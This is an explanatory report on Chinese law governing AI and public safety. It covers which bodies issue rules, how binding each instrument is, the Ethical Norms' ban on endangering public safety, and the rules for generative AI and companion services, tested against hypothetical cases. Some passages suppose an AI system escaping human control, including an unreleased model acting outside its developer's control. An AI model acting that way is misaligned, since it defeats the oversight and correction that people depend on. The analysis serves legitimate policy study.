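# Chinese rules on AI and public safety: prohibitions, risk monitoring and their legal force

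## Who makes Chinese AI rules and what kinds of documents they issue

China regulates the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, agency rules, technical standards and ethical codes. Some of these texts forbid uses of AI that endanger public safety, meaning the life, health and property of people at large. Others direct developers and officials to study, monitor and assess the risks of AI and give timely warning of them. The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Ethical Norms), an early text issued by a committee of experts in September 2021, does both and carries no penalty of its own. Many later texts also carry no penalty of their own, though a company may still have to comply with some of them, for instance to register a chatbot.

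China has no single national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed this on 4 November 2026, a day after an official of the state planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive law. Until such a law exists, how much a Chinese statement about AI risk matters depends on who issued it and in what form.

### The institutions

The Communist Party has authority over the state bodies that sign the rules. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, writes that Party commissions give political direction and approval but seldom work on the details of regulatory requirements. The two most important here are the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, chaired by Cai Qi, chief of staff to Party leader Xi Jinping, and the Central Science and Technology Commission, chaired by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's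 top committee. Sheehan warns that outsiders find the internal politics very hard to read and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and its Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets through the year, pass statutes. The Standing Committee also handles treaties. In November 2026, its leaders sent it a draft decision to approve the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Legal Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026).

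The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations that rank just below statutes, and it has issued the major national AI plans. Nearly all AI regulations, however, come from the ministries and agencies one level below it.

The most important rule-maker is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan says leads in writing and enforcing the country's binding AI rules. It is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which puts it close to the top leadership. The CAC has written rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also runs the system under which providers register their models and test them before release.

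The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's regulations and leads AI ethics review. Vice minister Xin Guobin told reporters in August 2026 that several cities were trying out ethics review, and an MIIT official said China had written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to China.org.cn's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

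The Ministry of Science and Technology had a larger role in the early years. Its expert committees produced the first ethical principles, and Sheehan judges that the ministry probably wrote the 2017 national AI plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) described its approach as the lightest of three then competing within the government, because it relied on ethical guidelines. After a reorganisation in 2023, the ministry moved towards advising the leadership on science strategy, and MIIT took over the lead on ethics review. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, meanwhile acquired an unpublished role coordinating AI policy across ministries.

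Two other bodies come up often in Chinese AI rules, though neither has ministerial rank. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, works under the CAC's guidance and writes most AI safety standards. It recently set up a working group solely for AI. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee is the expert group that published the Ethical Norms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). CSET's introduction points out that the document doesn't explain how the norms would be enforced or mention punishments.

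So many bodies are involved that it is hard to tell which one is responsible for the most serious risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) counts at least eight government and military bodies with a stake in these risks and finds that Beijing still has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate risks from the most advanced models.

### The ladder of documents

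Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety, sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). The table below divides those layers further and orders them from most to least binding on a company.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes, where it sets a duty | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force January 2026) |
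| State Council regulation | State Council | Yes | Network Data Security Management Regulations (2024), with a duty on generative AI providers to secure training data |
| Departmental measures | One or more ministries or agencies | Yes, within limits set by higher law | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Yes | GB 45438-2025, on how to label AI-generated content |
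| Policy opinion | State Council, ministries | Not directly; it steers officials | State Council opinions on the "AI+" programme (2025) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary on its face | GB/T 45654-2025, basic security requirements for generative AI |
| Technical document | TC260 | No | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) |
| Committee norm | Expert committee | No | Ethical Norms (2021) |

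The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, ranks statutes above State Council regulations, and those regulations above departmental rules. The premier signs State Council regulations, and the head of the department signs departmental rules. When a subject falls under two or more departments, they must either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation, which is one reason AI measures tend to have many signatories.

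Under Article 91 of the same law, a departmental rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies, or reduce their rights, without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. The CAC therefore needs such a basis to impose a new duty on AI developers. Titles can also be misleading here, because ministries sometimes attach texts called "measures" to ordinary notices, which rank below a signed departmental rule. The 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content were issued this way.

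A document with high legal rank does not always impose firm obligations. The Standing Committee added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 after some of its members, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, but the newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that it introduced no new legal requirements. The same amendment did raise the top fine for operators of critical infrastructure who neglect their cybersecurity duties, from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about US$1.43 million), according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026).

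Policy opinions are harder to rank by legal force. They tell lower levels of government what to work towards, and companies read them mainly as a sign of what rules may follow. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, published draft opinions on data rules for AI. The draft has twelve measures, including a mechanism to control risks from AI companies' outputs. Gao (2026), in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*, reported that the agency was asking for public comment, so the measures could still change.

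A technical document can also become a national standard. In February 2024 TC260 issued one on the security of generative AI services that named more than 30 risks and set out detailed checks on training data and model output. A draft national standard on the same subject followed in May 2024 and a final one in April 2025, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025). The final standard took effect that November. Nothing required the document to become a standard, but it did so in little more than a year.

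TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (the Safety Framework) has the same low rank. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" in an announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. When version 3.0 appeared, a state television presenter described it as guidance, not mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, replied in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still measure companies against it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster. They have some evidence for this, since TC260 had a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version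 1.0 ready four months after releasing it.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which is protection against accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is protection against attackers or threats to the state. Translators differ on which English word they use.

The Chinese wording of one promise in Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law can mean either "safety" or "security". The law firm HSF Kramer translates it as a promise to strengthen "risk monitoring and safety supervision", while National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) uses "enhancing security oversight". To an English reader, the first version suggests inspectors checking that AI products do not hurt anyone, much as they check cars or medicines, while the second suggests officials guarding networks and the state. The clause is in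 a cybersecurity statute, which favours "security", but the same sentence also mentions ethical norms and the healthy development of AI, which favour "safety".

English translations of 安全 vary, even in official documents. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it is "Safety" in the title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. DataGuidance's *China: TC260 releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) uses "safety" in its headline but calls the document a "Security Governance Framework" in the text.

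The Chinese term *anquan* has a political side that "AI safety" lacks in English. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines the generative AI standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write sample questions, which treat talk of democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. Colville concludes that political control comes first, and he cautions foreign researchers who think China is coming to share their concerns.

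Sheehan accepts much of this, writing that for most of the past five years the CAC concentrated on what it calls "content security", the political risk of what models say. In the last two years or so, it and its subordinate bodies have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of autonomous systems. The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Colville was reading a standard that had been in preparation since early 2024, while Sheehan is describing documents that mostly came later. A Chinese text on *anquan* may well cover censorship, accident prevention and defence against hackers together, and the balance between them is clear only from its detailed provisions.

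Compound terms narrow the meaning of *anquan*. *Gonggong anquan* means public safety, and *guojia anquan* means national security, the protection of the state. *Anquan shengchan* (production safety) is the legal term for preventing accidents in workplaces and industry. Chinese norms often list these as separate things to protect.

### Technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary today.

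The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. The training data may stay private, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese companies release many open-weight models, which pose a particular problem for regulators. According to version 3.0 of the Safety Framework, users can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy already in circulation.

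An AI agent plans and uses software tools to carry out tasks, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. An agent might book a trip, change files on a computer, or write and run a program. Version 3.0 treats this shift from answering to acting as a main source of new danger, because software mistakes can now affect the physical world. It also warns of loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

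### Main instruments, 2017–2026

- **July 2017:** The State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- **June 2019:** The expert committee issued governance principles for responsible AI.
- **25 September 2021:** The expert committee issued the Ethical Norms.
- **December 2021:** The CAC and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022.
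- **November 2022:** The CAC and two ministries issued rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, in force from January 2023.
- **July 2023:** The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force from August 2023.
- **September 2023:** The science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review across science and technology.
- **February 2024:** TC260 issued its technical document on generative AI security.
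- **9 September 2024:** TC260 released Safety Framework 1.0.
- **March 2025:** The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling measures for AI-generated content, in force from September 2025.
- **April 2025:** The standards authorities approved the national standard on generative AI security, in force from November 2025.
- **August 2025:** The State Council issued its "AI+" opinions on spreading AI through the economy.
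- **15 September 2025:** TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released Safety Framework 2.0.
- **28 October 2025:** The NPC Standing Committee added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law, in force from 1 January 2026.
- **3 April 2026:** MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review and services.
- **2026:** Regulators completed rules on AI companions that ban virtual partners for minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported.
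- **14 September 2026:** TC260 released Safety Framework 3.0.

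## What Chinese norms forbid where AI endangers public safety

Article 20 of the Ethical Norms is the broadest Chinese ban on dangerous uses of AI. It covers any use that endangers public safety, but it is one of the norms addressed to users. Binding rules on generative AI services and AI companions contain narrower bans, most of which restrict what a service may write or show.

### Article 20, clause by clause

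In the Chinese text, Article 20 consists of a short heading, "forbid rule-breaking and malicious use", and one sentence with four bans:

- a ban on using AI products and services that do not comply with laws, ethics and standards
- a ban on using AI products and services for illegal activities
- a strict ban on endangering national security, public safety and production safety
- a strict ban on harming the public interest

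The ban on using non-compliant products makes users answerable for what others built. It also doesn't distinguish between mandatory and recommended standards. Read literally, the Norms forbid a company to use a chatbot that fails a voluntary standard, even though the chatbot's maker was free to ignore that standard. The drafters may not have meant this, and an ordinary buyer could hardly check whether a product complies.

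The ban on illegal activities adds little to existing law, since fraud and poisoning are crimes with or without AI. It brings the rest of Chinese law into the Norms by reference.

For the last two bans, the drafters switched from *jinzhi* (禁止, "forbid") to *yanjin* (严禁, "strictly forbid"), which appears nowhere else in the document. The difference has no legal effect, because the Norms attach no penalty to either, but it shows what the committee thought most serious. The sentence ends with *deng* (等, "and so on"), so the list of protected interests is open-ended. *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the English version in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, omits "and so on" and shortens the heading to "Forbid malicious use".

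The wording of Article 20 leaves open whether it covers only deliberate acts. The shortened heading could lead an English reader to think it covers only people who mean harm, but the Chinese heading also covers rule-breaking, and neither strict ban mentions intent. One could still argue that the committee reserved Article 20 for deliberate acts, because Article 19 deals with carelessness in milder terms, under which users should "avoid" misuse, abuse and unintended damage to other people's lawful rights. The committee would have to settle the question, since Article 23 gives it the job of interpreting the Norms.

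The same committee's governance principles of June 2019 called on everyone involved in AI to avoid misuse and forbade both abuse and malicious use. In 2021 the committee narrowed the ban by moving abuse into Article 19, where users need only avoid it. It kept the outright ban for malicious and rule-breaking use, and made it much more specific by listing for the first time the interests that such use must not endanger.

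Article 2 of the Norms divides AI activities into management, research and development, supply, and use, and each has its own chapter. Article 20, the only article that mentions public safety by name, is in the chapter on use. The committee therefore addressed its one explicit ban on endangering the public to those who use AI rather than those who build it. "Use" includes buying, consuming and operating AI products, so a hospital or factory that runs an AI system is a user, as is a person typing into a chatbot. A developer is a user only when it operates a system itself.

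The Norms took effect under Article 25 on the day the committee published them, so AGORA is misleading when it labels them as proposed and not yet enacted.

### The four protected interests

The Norms define none of the four interests. The best guide to the meaning of public safety is the Criminal Law, which has a chapter on crimes of "endangering public safety" (*weihai gonggong anquan*), the same key words that Article 20 uses. The chapter headings in AsianLII's *Criminal Law* (1997) list crimes against state security first and crimes against public safety second, with separate later chapters for crimes against the person and against public order.

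English versions usually call the second chapter "public security", which can suggest policing. The official translation in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) uses "public security" in the heading and some articles, but "public safety" in others. The word *anquan* causes the same difficulty in the AI texts.

The chapter opens with arson, explosions, breaching dikes and releasing poisons, radioactive substances or pathogens. It then covers sabotage of transport, power and gas, followed by terrorism, hijacking, and illegal guns and explosives. The later articles deal with accidents on roads and railways, in the air, at work, on building sites and in schools. Most of these acts can hurt people the offender did not single out. Poisoning a reservoir falls under this chapter for that reason, while poisoning a relative would normally be charged under the chapter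 on crimes against the person.

A person can commit some of the crimes in the chapter without hurting anyone. Article 114, for example, applies to releasing poison even "if no serious consequence is caused". Article 115 also punishes people who cause such disasters negligently. If Article 20 of the Norms uses the phrase in the same sense, a user could break it by creating a danger to the public, perhaps through negligence, before anyone was harmed. But the Norms do not refer to the Criminal Law, so this reading rests only on the shared wording.

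Using AI to steal state secrets threatens national security without endangering bystanders. National security and public safety can also overlap, as when an attacker uses AI to shut down a power grid. The Criminal Law lists sabotage of power facilities as a crime against public safety, but officials might well see it as a threat to the state too.

The Norms list production safety as an interest separate from public safety, while the Criminal Law includes workplace accidents in its public safety chapter. By naming production safety separately, the committee made clear that Article 20 extends to factories and mines, where the people in danger are often a known group of employees rather than the public at large.

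The public interest is the broadest of the four. The committee used a different verb for it, *sunhai* (to harm) instead of *weihai* (to endanger), which suggests actual damage more than risk. The Criminal Law has no chapter by this name, and the nearest equivalents are its chapters on market order and public order. A school authority that knowingly used a biased system to mark entrance exams might harm the public interest without threatening anyone's life or health.

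### What the Norms require of developers and suppliers

Article 10, the main restriction on research, says developers should exercise self-discipline, review their own work and "not engage in" AI research that violates ethics. AGORA's version calls the review "self-censorship", which sounds political, though the duty is more naturally read as self-examination. The article does not mention danger to the public, give examples of unethical research or appoint anyone to judge it, so developers are left to judge for themselves. Article 12 adds that they should make systems more reliable, controllable and resistant to interference, and "gradually" make them possible to verify and audit.

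Article 15 sets a firmer rule for suppliers, who "must not" operate, sell or provide products and services that fall short of quality standards. They should also avoid harming people's physical safety, property and privacy through design defects. If a product is dangerous in a way that no standard covers, the ban does not apply, and the supplier has only the weaker duty to avoid harm.

Under Article 3(4), which applies to everybody, people have the right to refuse an AI service and the right to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. AI must also always remain under human control. The Chinese verb for "halt", *zhongzhi* (中止), means to break off or suspend. AGORA translates it as "suspend", but CSET translates it as "terminate". The difference matters because an operator can restart a suspended system. AGORA also adds the word "meaningful" before "human control", which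 is not in the Chinese.

Article 3(4) gives the right to halt to "humans" without specifying which ones. For a driverless taxi, that could mean the passenger, the company's remote operator, a police officer or a pedestrian in its path. The article does not require manufacturers to fit a stop button, although suppliers are expected to help others intervene in emergencies under Article 17.

The Norms use their harshest language for users, a plain "must not" for suppliers, and an appeal to conscience for researchers. There is a reasonable case for being strictest with users, since the same model can help a chemist or a poisoner and the user decides the purpose. But users usually cannot see what a model is capable of and cannot repair it, whereas a developer can remove a dangerous ability for all users at once. If the aim is to protect the public from powerful systems, the firmest duties should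 fall on developers rather than users.

TC260 has since divided the duties differently in another non-binding text. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the committee's draft ethics guidelines of April 2026 included a duty on developers to keep audit logs and set up ways to recall systems after incidents. Service providers would have to let users refuse or stop AI. The draft advised users to keep their independent judgment and avoid harmful purposes, which is much milder than "strictly forbidden". The committee had issued version 1.0 by June, and Mok's (2026) summary, in *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, highlights its warning against blind reliance on AI. The only outright prohibition on developers that DLA Piper reports from the draft is on AI designed to replace human jobs, not on AI that endangers the public.

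### Binding bans on services for the public

The Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the bans in Article 4 apply to "the provision and use" of these services, so they bind users as well as providers.

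The measures on AI companions are narrower. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They apply to services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools unless these also offer such interaction. The December 2025 draft had covered all human-like AI, according to AI Safety in China.

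The table sorts the main bans in both sets of measures by the harm they address. Its entries for the companion measures follow a complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa and the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| Provision | What it bans | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, Art. 4(1) | Content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false | Content |
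| Generative AI, Art. 4(3) | Using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition | Markets |
| Generative AI, Art. 4(4) | Endangering other people's physical or mental health; violating their privacy, image or reputation | Partly physical danger |
| Companions, Art. 8(1) | Subversive, terrorist, violent or obscene content; incitement to crime; rumours; insults | Content |
| Companions, Art. 8(2) | Content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide; verbal abuse | Physical and mental harm to the user |
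| Companions, Art. 8(3) | Content that draws out secrets or personal information | Confidentiality |
| Companions, Art. 8(4) | Content for minors that may lead them to copy unsafe acts, have extreme emotions or form bad habits | Physical and mental harm to minors |
| Companions, Art. 8(5) | Flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer | Psychological harm |
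| Companions, Art. 8(6) | Manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests | Psychological harm |
| Companions, Art. 8(7) | Anything else that laws or state rules forbid | Open |
| Companions, Art. 14 | Virtual partners or relatives for minors | Psychological harm |

Both sets of measures open by listing national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations as the interests they protect, but neither names public safety. DLA Piper's summaries of the earlier rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms similarly mention bans on endangering "national security and public interests". A threat to the public's physical safety could come under the public interest, but a regulator would have to argue that it does.

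The omission fits the reasons officials gave in 2023. In published answers to reporters' questions, they said the generative AI measures responded to false information, misuse of personal data, weak data security and discrimination. They did not mention physical danger. Article 4(4), on other people's health, is the only ban in those measures that plainly covers physical danger.

The companion measures give more weight to physical harm, though mainly harm to the user. Besides the bans on encouraging suicide and on leading children into unsafe acts, Article 13 requires a provider to step in when a user's life is clearly in danger, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation. AI Safety in China judges that the final version dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Article 10 bars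 providers from aiming to addict users, control them psychologically or replace their social contact. Under Article 24, a provider that discovers a major safety risk must respond, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service.

These rules would help a lonely teenager a great deal, but they do much less to protect a stranger whom a user intends to hurt. The agencies reserved the higher of the measures' two fines for violations that harm someone's life or health.

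### Case 1: a user seeks help to make a poison

If a user asks a public chatbot how to make a poison, planning to release it in a crowded station, both Article 20's ban on using AI for illegal activities and its strict ban on endangering public safety apply. If the user planned to poison one particular person instead, the public safety clause would probably not apply, judging by how the Criminal Law divides its chapters, but the clause on illegal activities still would.

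The Criminal Law covers releasing poison (Article 114) and illegally making, trading, transporting or storing it in a way that endangers the public (Article 125). Neither article covers asking a chatbot about poison, but doing so might count as preparation for a crime. Article 120b expressly covers preparing for terrorist activity.

A provider's obligations under the generative AI measures depend partly on how one phrase in Article 4(1) is read. The article bans 虚假有害信息, which AGORA translates as "fake and harmful information" and DLA Piper as "false or harmful information". The Chinese phrase puts the two adjectives side by side with no conjunction. A working recipe for poison is harmful but true, so the ban covers it on DLA Piper's reading, but on AGORA's only if another statute prohibits that content.

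Article 4(4) is a safer basis, because a provider that gives a poisoner usable instructions arguably endangers the health of others. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaged in illegal activity must also act against the user, for instance by issuing a warning, restricting functions or suspending the account, and must keep records and report to the authorities. This duty begins when the provider discovers the activity, which may be after the chatbot has answered.

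Neither set of measures mentions chemical or biological weapons, or limits how much dangerous knowledge a model may have. Technical standards can supply some of this detail. But the research centre CSET says in its introduction to the final national standard on generative AI, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given fierce competition and how fast Chinese companies release models.

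If the chatbot were an AI companion, the companion measures would add only a little. They ban content that incites crime, but answering a question is not obviously incitement. They also ban content that damages physical health, but that ban concerns users' own health.

The case is harder with an open-weight model, because no provider monitors the conversation when a user runs the model on a home computer. The 2023 measures define a provider as someone who offers generative AI services, including through programming interfaces "and other means", but do not specify whether publishing a model's parameters counts as offering a service.

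### Case 2: a laboratory trains a dangerous model and never releases it

Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore would not apply to a company that trained a model that could plan cyberattacks on power stations but kept it in-house.

The CAC's draft of April 2023 lacked this explicit exemption. In *平衡与发展*, a commentary by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explain that the final text added it in response to public comments. They welcomed it for greatly reducing the compliance burden during model development, and noted that it eased the worries of companies that wanted to use generative AI internally, for example to work more efficiently. The exemption also covers a company that uses a dangerous model internally. Latham &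 Watkins think the companion measures probably don't cover research and internal use either, for the same reason.

That leaves the Ethical Norms. Article 2 treats training as a research activity, so the chapter containing Article 20 does not obviously apply, at least until the company starts operating the model. Article 10 applies, and building a tool to attack power stations looks like unethical research. However, a laboratory could reply that it built the model to test defences, and Article 10 gives no criteria for judging whether that reason is good enough. Article 3(4) is more useful because it requires human control over all AI activities, with no exception for research.

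None of these texts defines a dangerous model or specifies when a laboratory must stop training. But an unreleased model can endanger the public if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it acts outside the company's control. Unlike these bans, the rules on ethics review apply to work inside laboratories.

### Case 3: a chatbot spreads a false disaster alert

Chinese rules on AI and public safety are most detailed when the danger comes from false content, such as a chatbot wrongly telling thousands of users that a dam above their city has burst.

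Article 4(1) of the generative AI measures bans false and harmful information, which covers the alert under either translation. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. Once the provider discovers the error, Article 14 requires it to act promptly, for instance by stopping and removing the message, to correct the model through further training, and to report to the authorities. If users pass the alert on as a fabricated video, the deepfake rules also apply, since they forbid any organisation or individual to produce or distribute fake news with such tools. A companion service that sent the alert would break the ban on spreading rumours.

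It is less clear how far these rules apply to the unintended false statements that language models sometimes produce. Article 4(5) requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy, so a provider could argue that it took such measures and that the ban on false information does not cover an occasional error. Article 4(1) contains no such exception, but it also does not state that intent is irrelevant.

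Article 14 also does not require the provider to tell the people who saw the alert that it was false. Telling them may be the most urgent step for public safety, because they may already be driving out of the city, or may ignore a real warning after one false alarm.

Under the Ethical Norms, someone who spread the alert knowing it was false could breach both strict bans in Article 20. Someone who forwarded it in good faith fits better under Article 19, which covers unintended harm. The comparison with criminal law is less certain, because the Criminal Law's chapter on public safety contains no general offence of spreading false alarms. The closest offence is in Article 139a, which covers people who delay a rescue by failing to report an accident they have a duty to report, or by reporting it falsely.

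### Case 4: a factory robot injures a worker

If an AI-controlled robot arm swings without warning and breaks a worker's shoulder, Article 20's ban on endangering production safety fits the case almost perfectly. The ban applies to the factory, which is a user because it bought and operates the robot. Article 15 applies to the supplier if the arm had a defect or fell below quality standards. Under Article 3(4), someone should also have been able to stop the arm.

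The binding AI measures do not help the worker. The 2023 measures regulate services that generate content for the public, and a robot arm on a production line neither generates content nor serves the public. The companion measures are even less relevant to this case.

Ordinary safety law fills part of the gap. Article 134 of the Criminal Law punishes people who break workplace safety rules and so cause heavy casualties or other serious consequences. Article 135 applies when such consequences result from equipment or working conditions that fall short of state regulations. A single broken shoulder might not be serious enough for either. Article 134a does not require an injury. Among other things, it covers switching off safety alarms or protective equipment and so creating a real danger of a major accident. A manager who disabled the robot's emergency stop to keep the line moving might fall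 under it if the likely accident were grave enough.

All three offences require a breach of safety rules, so their application to AI-driven machines depends on which rules cover those machines. In 2026 MIIT published a system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe it as a response to the physical safety and liability problems that arise when AI operates in the physical world. Such standards would also make the Ethical Norms more precise, because Article 15 bars suppliers from selling products that fail quality standards and Article 20 bars factories from using products that do not comply with them.

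The case is hardest when the robot met every standard, the factory followed every rule, and the arm moved as it did because of something the system had learned. Article 3(5) of the Norms states that humans are ultimately responsible for AI and that everyone's responsibilities should be clear. It does not specify how to divide responsibility among the factory, the manufacturer and the company that trained the model.

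## How much legal force each measure has

A measure's wording or rank alone does not show how far it binds a company. A factory whose AI-controlled robot injures a worker may break Article 20 of the Ethical Norms, but no authority can fine it for that breach. A chatbot provider that knowingly leaves a false disaster alert online risks a fine, even though the rules on chatbots use milder words than the Norms.

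### The three-part test

Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues offered a more exact measure in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), an article about international agreements. Scholars of soft law, meaning rules without full legal force, still use it. It divides legal force into three parts:

- **Obligation:** must the people or bodies addressed obey?
- **Precision:** is it clear what the text requires or forbids?
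- **Delegation:** can someone else interpret the text and enforce it?

Each part is a matter of degree and can vary independently. For example, a treaty can be strict but vague, and a technical code can be exact but optional.

Abbott et al.'s "The Concept of Legalization" describes delegation to third parties such as international courts. For China, the test also has to count agencies, which often interpret and enforce rules they wrote themselves. MIIT, for example, interprets the Ethics Review Measures together with other departments. This is still delegation because a company has to satisfy someone other than itself, but the agency is less independent of the rule than a court would be.

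A measure is binding if companies must obey it and it lets an authority act against those that don't. It is non-binding if companies can ignore it without legal consequences. A semi-binding measure has no penalty of its own, but a company that ignores it may fail to complete a filing, incur a penalty under another law or lose a lawsuit. How precise a measure is doesn't determine its category, but officials can turn a precise voluntary standard into a test far more easily than a vague one.

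The scores below are judgements about how each text affects companies.

| Measure | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, security and content duties | High: a statute sets the duties | Medium: exact fines, broad duties | High: authorities can fine companies or close services | Binding |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | High: providers must comply | Medium: some open terms, such as "effective measures" | High: regulators can order corrections or suspend a service | Binding |
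| AI companion measures (2026) | High: providers must comply | Medium: specific bans, but dependence is hard to measure | High: the measures contain their own fines | Binding |
| Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 | High: mandatory | High: it specifies how to label content | High: regulators can check labels and act on failures | Binding |
| Ethics Review Measures (2026) | High on paper: companies "shall" review risky work | Medium: clear deadlines, but criteria such as "reasonable" | Medium: company committees decide most cases; other laws supply penalties | Semi-binding |
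| Generative AI standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Low on its face: recommended only | High: 31 listed risks and a minimum number of test questions | Medium: officials can use it to judge a filing | Semi-binding |
| Supreme People's Court Opinion (2026) | Medium: it guides judges, who then bind companies | Medium: factors to weigh, without fixed weights | High: courts apply it | Semi-binding |
| Safety Framework 3.0 (2026) | Low: guidance | Medium: detailed on risks, general on remedies | Low: no body has to check compliance | Non-binding |
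| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | None for companies: only the state makes promises | Low: no steps, deadlines or thresholds | Low: no named agency or sanction | Non-binding |
| Ethical Norms (2021) | Low: no legal duty, despite "strictly forbid" | Low: key terms undefined | Low: the committee that wrote them explains them, and nobody punishes breaches | Non-binding |

### Why two databases class the Ethical Norms differently

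Two public databases of AI policy label the Norms differently. The OECD's entry, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, lists them as "Non-binding" and "Active". AGORA still lists them as "proposed", although they took effect in 2021.

These labels measure different things. The OECD records whether a policy is in operation separately from whether it is binding, so a code of ethics can be active without being law. AGORA's label tracks a document's progress towards enactment, which suits bills and draft regulations but not an expert committee's code, which would not go through a legislature. The label could also be a mistake, since AGORA does not explain its choice and a second editor has not yet reviewed the entry.

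Article 24 of the Norms invites government departments, companies and universities to write more specific rules based on the Norms. A weak norm can gain force this way if a stronger text repeats its content, but it can also gain force without a change in its own status. There are four main routes.

### Penalties borrowed from other statutes

The Ethics Review Measures contain no fines. Under Article 32, the authorities punish violations according to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and "other relevant laws". Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the measures in full.

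To use Article 32, an official must find a provision in one of those laws that covers what the company did and apply that provision's penalty. This is easy if a company skips its ethics review and then leaks the personal data it used for training. The data laws already punish the leak, so the ethics violation adds little to the case.

Penalising a violation is much harder if nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a company develops a highly autonomous control system for a chemical plant without any ethics review. The measures require such systems to undergo expert re-examination, a second review organised by the authorities, so the violation is serious. But the revised penalty articles of the Cybersecurity Law do not mention ethics review, and the company may not have mishandled any data.

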